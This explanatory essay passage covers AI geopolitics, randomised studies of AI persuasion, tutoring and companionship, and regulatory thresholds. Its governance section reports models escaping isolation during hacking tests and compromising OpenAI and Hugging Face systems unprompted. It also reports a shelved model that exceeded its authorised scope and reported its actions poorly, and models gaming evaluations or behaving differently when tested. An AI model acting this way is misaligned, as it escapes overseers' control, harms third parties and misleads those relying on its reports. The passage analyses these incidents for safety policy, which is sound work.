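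Limiting access to the strongest models gives defenders time but leaves more power with the companies that control access. Publishing the models reduces those companies' power but gives defenders less time. Davidson and colleagues' proposal to share the models with several independent parties is a reasonable compromise, because it prevents exclusive control without making them available to everyone, including criminals.

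### The United States and China

Some strategists believe that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world for the foreseeable future. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and can't keep the necessary knowledge secret. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading US ones.

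The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from using a general-purpose technology well than from inventing it. Suppose one country has the best AI, which cuts costs by 30% wherever people use it, but they use it for only a fifth of all work, so the country saves 6% overall. A second country has an older model that cuts costs by 20%, but people use it for two-fifths of all work, so the country saves 8%. On this view, the United States has an advantage mainly because it is ahead of China in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training.

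It also has far more computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Its chips are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s and use 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap", published the same month, estimates that the site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

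Electricity explains only part of this difference. Horinger has 18% as much power as Colossus 2, which had about 946 megawatts in September, but only 7% as much computing capacity. Its chips therefore do less than half as much computation for each unit of power. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will have only about 3% of that capacity by then, though China may build larger sites elsewhere.

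Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

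US policy could narrow the gap much faster. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

Computing capacity matters for Ding's argument too, because a country needs chips both to train AI and to run it in hospitals, factories and offices. But Chinese models are only months behind the leading ones even though China has far less computing capacity, so an advantage in hardware doesn't produce a proportional advantage in capability.

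Whether a lead of a few months could become permanent depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If both countries' effective compute grows tenfold a year, a six-month lead gives the leader 3.2 times as much as its rival, and that ratio stays constant. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year, the same six months would give it 10 times as much. A lasting lead would therefore be more likely if AI's self-improvement kept accelerating and the leader could stop its discoveries from spreading, neither of which requires AGI by any particular definition.

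Even a temporary lead could matter in some fields. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that a lead of a few months makes little difference to a country's productivity, since firms take years to reorganise. A few months of exclusive access to much better hacking tools could be more valuable, because a government could use them immediately to steal secrets or hide malicious software in its rival's networks.

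Rivals may also act on the belief that a threshold is near, even if none exists. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden social break that people cause because they expect a technological one. The risk is greater between states because governments don't distinguish companies from countries as sharply as the law does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as evidence of American state power. The US government has since offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. If an American company announced that it had reached AGI, Chinese leaders might therefore respond as though the US government had acquired a new weapon, whatever the company meant by the term.

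## How does continued improvement change social life?

AI can affect how people argue, study and spend their evenings whether or not anyone builds AGI. Researchers have tested many of these effects in randomised experiments, where chance decides who gets the AI. In most of the experiments so far, how people came to use the AI and how it was set up mattered more than the quality of the model, so a new generation of models may not persuade, teach or comfort people more than the last.

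One reason is that two things determine the effect on a whole population:

average effect = share of people who really use the AI × effect on each of them

Suppose an AI tutor raises test scores by 0.3 standard deviations (SD) among students who use it properly, enough to lift an average student above about 62% of the others. If only 5% of students use it properly, the average gain across all students is 0.015 SD. A tutor that taught twice as well would raise that to 0.03 SD, while getting half the students to use the original tutor properly would raise it to 0.15 SD.

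### Chatbots against champion debaters

AI is now more persuasive than almost anyone in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well chatbots and people changed opinions on British policy. Participants rated a proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000.

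The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After about eight hours of this coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it writes. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

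AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate. After a conversation, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers, who came from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also could not detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

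A change in people's opinions is also a poor predictor of what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI persuaded people to sign real petitions and give money, but its effects on attitudes were not correlated with its effects on behaviour.

### Do better models persuade more?

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. An early study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), compared short political messages from 24 models and found sharply diminishing returns to size. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which most models could soon do.

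Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues repeated the comparison with conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), using 19 models and almost 77,000 participants. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after pre-training. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase, a developer would need around 160 times as much compute to gain 3.5 points from scale alone.

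Cheaper methods also made models more persuasive. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, which raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. The methods that increased persuasiveness also made models less accurate.

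Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) conclude that gains in general capability have made AI models substantially more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, they found that talking to a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. A similar experiment with an older model had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion.

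Their ranking of the models fits that conclusion less well. Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it was the least persuasive model they tested, and Claude models were the most persuasive. Companies' training choices probably explain much of this difference, so a general benchmark score is weak evidence of how persuasive a model is.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

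Nearly all these experiments paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people talk about whatever they liked. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began to argue against the participants' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone), but were supposed to bring it up only when it fitted the conversation. Everyone else kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

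Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot had few good opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it come up. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics to the app in the last three weeks. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

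Both parts of the formula were therefore small. The covert instruction raised the share of people who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved those people by 0.068 SD. Multiplying the two gives 0.035 SD, almost exactly the average effect.

The choice of model mattered much less than whether the persuasion was open or covert. Going from open to covert persuasion cut the effect by about nine-tenths. In a separate test of open conversations about basic income, Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56. Sonnet's effect was nearly 50% larger, though chance could account for some of the difference.

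A company could push harder than the researchers did by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it, or by having it bring up politics more often. But even with this restrained attempt, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Outsiders could also catch a company by regularly sending its chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

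Small effects can still decide close elections. If 40% of voters used a chatbot and it persuaded 1% of them to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.8 percentage points. The true effect in an election would probably be smaller, because people hold firmer views about candidates than about basic income. People also seldom ask chatbots about elections. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

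### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools can require people to use AI, which removes one obstacle that covert persuasion faced. Even so, three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in junior secondary school | Middle-school students behind in mathematics | 2,379 undergraduates |
| AI tutor | Google's Gemini | Khan Academy's Khanmigo | A study assistant based on GPT-4o |
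| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Who decided when to use it | Mostly teachers | Mostly students | Mostly students |
| Measure | Mathematics test | Mathematics test | Final grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

In the Sierra Leone trial described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), students used the AI tutor during lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs worked on it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Google asked for 12 hours of use, and 69% of students reached that. The gain is equivalent to more than a year of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, though the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

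Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons without Gemini, in a country short of qualified teachers, so the result might not carry over to schools with more of them. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most, which could widen gaps between classmates.

In Tennessee, students practised on Khan Academy's website during remedial lessons and could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found gains much like those from Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried the tutor, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen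 student, but "most students don't use it that way."

The University of Maryland wanted evidence before offering its AI assistant to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add it to their courses. Compared with students in other sections of the same course, those with the assistant got lower grades and participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments (−0.90 SD). About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. The assistant probably replaced some of the work students would have learned from.

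That result is less certain than its size suggests. With only 30 instructors, differences in teaching or grading could have affected it even after random assignment. Across all courses, including those without an exact match, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD and only weakly significant.

### Why the results differ

The trials used different models, so capability might explain some of the differences in their results. The Maryland trial used GPT-4o, which was already old when the trial began in autumn 2025, while the students in Sierra Leone had two newer Gemini models. But a better model might also have made it easier for Maryland's students to skip the work.

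The design of an AI tool can determine whether it hurts learning, even when the underlying model is the same. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which gave some high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4. These students solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without AI. Other students used a version of GPT-4 that guided them as a tutor would, and they avoided this harm.

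University students can benefit too. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built their own AI tools for their courses. Students' scores rose by 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised written exams without AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other studies, so Maryland's loss is unusual.

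*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 AI tutors with human ones. Students took a practice test for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, then had an hour of tutoring and took another test. On average, AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, and AI tutoring added about 6 percentage points compared with no tutoring. Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, matched the human tutors for about 7 cents a session. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $21.24 a session, but its students learned about as much as those of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cost a twentieth as much.

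For this kind of teaching, many models are already good enough, so further improvement may do little. The students in StudentBench had an hour set aside and an exam to practise for, but getting students to use the tutor is much harder in ordinary schools. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of two districts where students were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI tutor but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in the other.

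Better design can raise those numbers. Barshay describes a tutor called Goblins that students in Arizona could speak to in several languages, while teachers chose the problems. Half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week. Those students also did better in mathematics, but they may already have been more motivated. More capable models could help after all, if natural speech or remembering a student's past mistakes makes students want to come back.

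### Companionship

People choose how much to talk to a chatbot for company, which makes its effects hard to measure. If heavy users are lonely, the chatbot may be the cause, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely.

Short conversations with an AI companion seem to make people less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that these conversations helped about as much as talking to another person. The relief recurred after each session over a week, and feeling heard appeared to explain much of it. A week is too short to show whether people later spend less time with friends.

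*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. Participants were randomly assigned to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The type of chatbot and conversation had fairly small effects. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, but participants chose how much to use it, so the trial can't show whether heavier use caused these differences. It also can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because they all had one. Average use was only about five minutes a day, far less than that of someone who treats a chatbot as a partner.

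*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) came closest to isolating the effect of design. In trials with 3,532 people, the researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior. People found a moderate level most appealing. Over a month, they enjoyed the conversations less but became more attached, and their psychological and social health did not measurably improve.

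A developer could therefore change how attached people become without making the model more capable. Competition for users gives companies a reason to choose settings that bring people back, even if those settings do nothing for loneliness. None of these studies followed people for years, or followed children whose first close confidant was a chatbot, and slow effects would matter most in those cases.

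### Political advertisements and generated music

Better models have made political videos and songs much cheaper to produce. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported in "Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads" (November 2026) that spending on such ads in the US midterm elections was over 3,000 times as high as in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90% of them. The increase is so large mainly because hardly anyone had promoted these ads before, with spending in 2024 at about $60,000 at most.

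Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% did not disclose it. These figures are not evidence that the ads changed votes. AI makes ads cheaper to produce, but campaigns still have to pay to show them.

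The gap between production and attention is even wider in music. "AI music toggle lets users filter content", an October 2026 announcement by the streaming service Deezer, reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, typically generated by computers programmed to play the tracks and collect royalties. If AI tracks had 2% of streams and 85% of those were fake, real listening to AI tracks would make up 0.3% of all streams.

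AI-generated tracks find few listeners on Deezer, but this doesn't show that people dislike the music. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and most new songs by human musicians also find few listeners. A service that recommended AI tracks, perhaps because it paid lower royalties on them, could give them a much larger audience even if the models didn't improve. Musicians may lose income before then if shops and advertisers use generated background music, which listeners don't choose.

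### What the public and experts expect

The public expects much less benefit from AI than AI experts do. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts identified through conferences in the field. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. For people's jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%. The two groups nearly agreed about elections, where 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect.

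In a second Pew survey, from June 2025, half of American adults said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% said it would make them better.

Both surveys came before most of the advances of 2026, so opinions may have changed since. The experts have a professional stake in AI, which may make them more hopeful. They know more than the public about what models can do, but the tutoring trials suggest that what models can do only partly predicts what happens when ordinary people use them. Teachers and parents may be better able to predict whether a teenager will ask a chatbot for help with an essay or have it write the whole thing.

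## How can rules work when there is no clear line to cross?

Parents and teachers can adjust to better AI gradually, but a developer either has to report a model to the regulator or doesn't, and a contract either ends or continues. People who write rules therefore have to draw lines even where the danger rises smoothly. Speed limits do this too, since no particular speed makes driving suddenly dangerous. They work because cars change slowly and cameras can measure speed accurately. AI changes quickly, and nobody can measure its dangerous abilities nearly as well.

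### Compute lines

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and mostly requires disclosure. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

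Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the European line. A compute line also spares universities and small firms, which can't afford such runs.

The weakness is that the same ability takes less compute every year. Cheaper chips don't matter here, because they lower the price of an operation and not the number of operations. Better algorithms do matter. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability threefold a year, the figure Genewein and colleagues use, and start from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra:

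| Years after Astra | Operations needed to match it | Over California's line? | Over the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.04 × 10^26 | Barely | Yes |
| 3 | 3.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Barely |
| 5 | 3.9 × 10^24 | No | No |

After three years, a developer could train a model as capable as Astra without taking on any of SB 53's duties for frontier models. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the high estimate, that point would come after only 15 months. It could also come later than the table implies, because some algorithmic gains appear only in very large training runs.

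Whether lawmakers should move the line depends on what it is for. If they want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, they have to lower it as algorithms improve, which would bring it from 10^25 down to about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. If they want to watch the newest models, whose abilities nobody knows yet, they have to raise it as training runs grow, which would take it up to 1.8 × 10^26 in the same time at the recent growth of 4.3-fold a year. One number can't serve both purposes, but the European law gives some flexibility because the Commission can change the number or designate a model that falls below it.

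Neither law counts the compute a model uses when it answers, so a model can stay below the line even if its users make it more capable after training by letting it reason for longer.

### Capability lines

Companies' safety frameworks try to draw the line at dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The commitments are typically conditional. For example, if a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company will not release it without certain safeguards. OpenAI uses both compute and ability thresholds. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules and uses the legal compute thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework, under which it rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, doesn't depend on those thresholds.

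A model with a dangerous ability would cross a capability line however little it cost to train, but the ability is hard to measure. Suppose a company will restrict any model that can complete half of a certain kind of hacking task, and it tests each model on 100 of them. A model with a true success rate of 52% would score below 50 about 31% of the time by chance. If the company instead restricts any model that scores 40 or more, it will miss that model less than 1% of the time. But about 70% of the time, it will also restrict a model with a true rate of 42%, which the rule was meant to allow.

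In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. By December, OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI*.

A safety margin protects against bad luck in testing, but not against a model that behaves differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

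Companies can also move lines they drew themselves. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February 2026. OpenAI began rewriting its own framework in August. That change looks more like tightening than loosening in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), because the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

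The August changes were prompted by an incident that a threshold applied at release could not have prevented. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. The company describes full "safety cases", like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal that AI developers can't yet meet with the same rigour.

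### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after troubling behaviour in safety tests, and the decision had little to do with a capability line. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) describes a model that could do more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not release it.

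A model that OpenAI shelved had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other concerned how it reported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so the improvement had not carried over to the next version.

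Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible test when nobody knows what level of deception would be safe. But if a company tolerates a decline of two percentage points each time because that is within the margin of error, the total decline could reach 20 points after ten releases.

The episode is decent evidence that a leading company will give up a launch over safety, but weaker evidence that companies will do so when they have a lot to lose. OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November, so the decision set it back by weeks rather than a generation of models. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself.

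### Can a company tell where it stands?

In October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its own models being misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess, given in "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", was that Anthropic was right.

METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

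If the risk is low because models have limited ability, each better model weakens that reassurance, and no test result shows when the risk stops being low. METR's companion review found that the same models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A company can't easily promise what it will do at a threshold if it can't tell whether it has crossed it.

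Anthropic is only one company, and it let outsiders see more than most do. But other developers probably have the same problem, since they all rely on similar tests. This suggests that outside reviewers need access to the evidence itself, including the parts a company would rather not publish.

### The AGI clause

The vaguest line was in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. This let OpenAI raise money for computing power and still keep its most important invention for its stated mission of benefiting everyone.

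As models improved, the vague definition of AGI became a commercial risk, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft stood to gain from disputing that claim. Their 2023 agreement reportedly used a test of $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but a company might pass the test with a product that nobody would call AGI.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI came first, but OpenAI's revenue payments would stop once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before a declaration, its models would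 be subject to compute thresholds far above the largest systems of the time.

Under the present agreement, dated April 27, 2026, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and OpenAI (2026) describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applies. In September, Greg Brockman said that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports Willison's reading.

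So the companies switched from a threshold that nobody could locate to dates and a sum of money, which any accountant can check. This worked because they were mainly dividing income. The same solution is less useful to a regulator, because a date doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

### Access before release in the United States

The US government has intervened in AI model releases without a public line for when it will do so. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework through which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's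 request. Lawfare's October analysis, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", treats the result as licensing in practice.

Officials with this much discretion can respond to a dangerous model whatever its training compute, without waiting for a legislature to define the danger. But a developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it equally to every company. The Information reported in November that the government would not disclose how its testing framework works ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework"). Anthropic's models came back after 19 days, and without a published standard, the public has no good way to judge whether the withdrawal averted a real danger or the return was premature.

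### Monitoring and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely less on such lines. In *AI Snake Oil* they urge policymakers to stop fixating on AGI and work on the productive and safe spread of AI, including the AI that already exists. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* proposes resilience as the main policy, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that keeps offline backups and can work on paper for a week will suffer less from a cyberattack, whichever AI model the attackers used. Governments can also collect incident reports, test models repeatedly after release and tighten the rules as evidence comes in.

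OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI may help people defending computer systems more than people attacking them. OpenAI wants governments to use that time to get advanced AI to defenders and to fix old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. It also wants them to establish safeguards now and strengthen the rules repeatedly. Much of this would be worth funding even if AI stopped improving.

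The main objection is that monitoring may reveal a fast change too late. Suppose a government needs three months to notice a new danger, a year to pass a law and six months to put it into effect. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow eightfold in those 21 months. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it will grow more than fiftyfold, and the law will address agents that few people still use. A feedback loop in AI research would make this worse. Resilience also has limits, because a society can't recover from every harm.

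But acting early is risky too. Governments that move too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The most practical way to ease it is to decide how to respond before the evidence arrives. For instance, a legislature could let a regulator halt a training run for 60 days if specified warning signs of self-improvement appear. The monitoring would then lead to action within days, and the pause would expire if the alarm proved false.

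Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed extending this idea to the whole industry. Under the plan described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The thresholds could change as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, had made a similar point to Axios in August about OpenAI's own pause. However, he wants governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems altogether.

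OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which expresses a model's average uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity threshold would cover a model that was trained with little compute but predicts as well as one trained with much more. However, perplexity varies within a narrow range. In the earlier worked example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered it only from 6.9 to 6.1. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, and OpenAI accepts that other tests would have to detect those gains. It wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but it has not yet proposed where to set the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.
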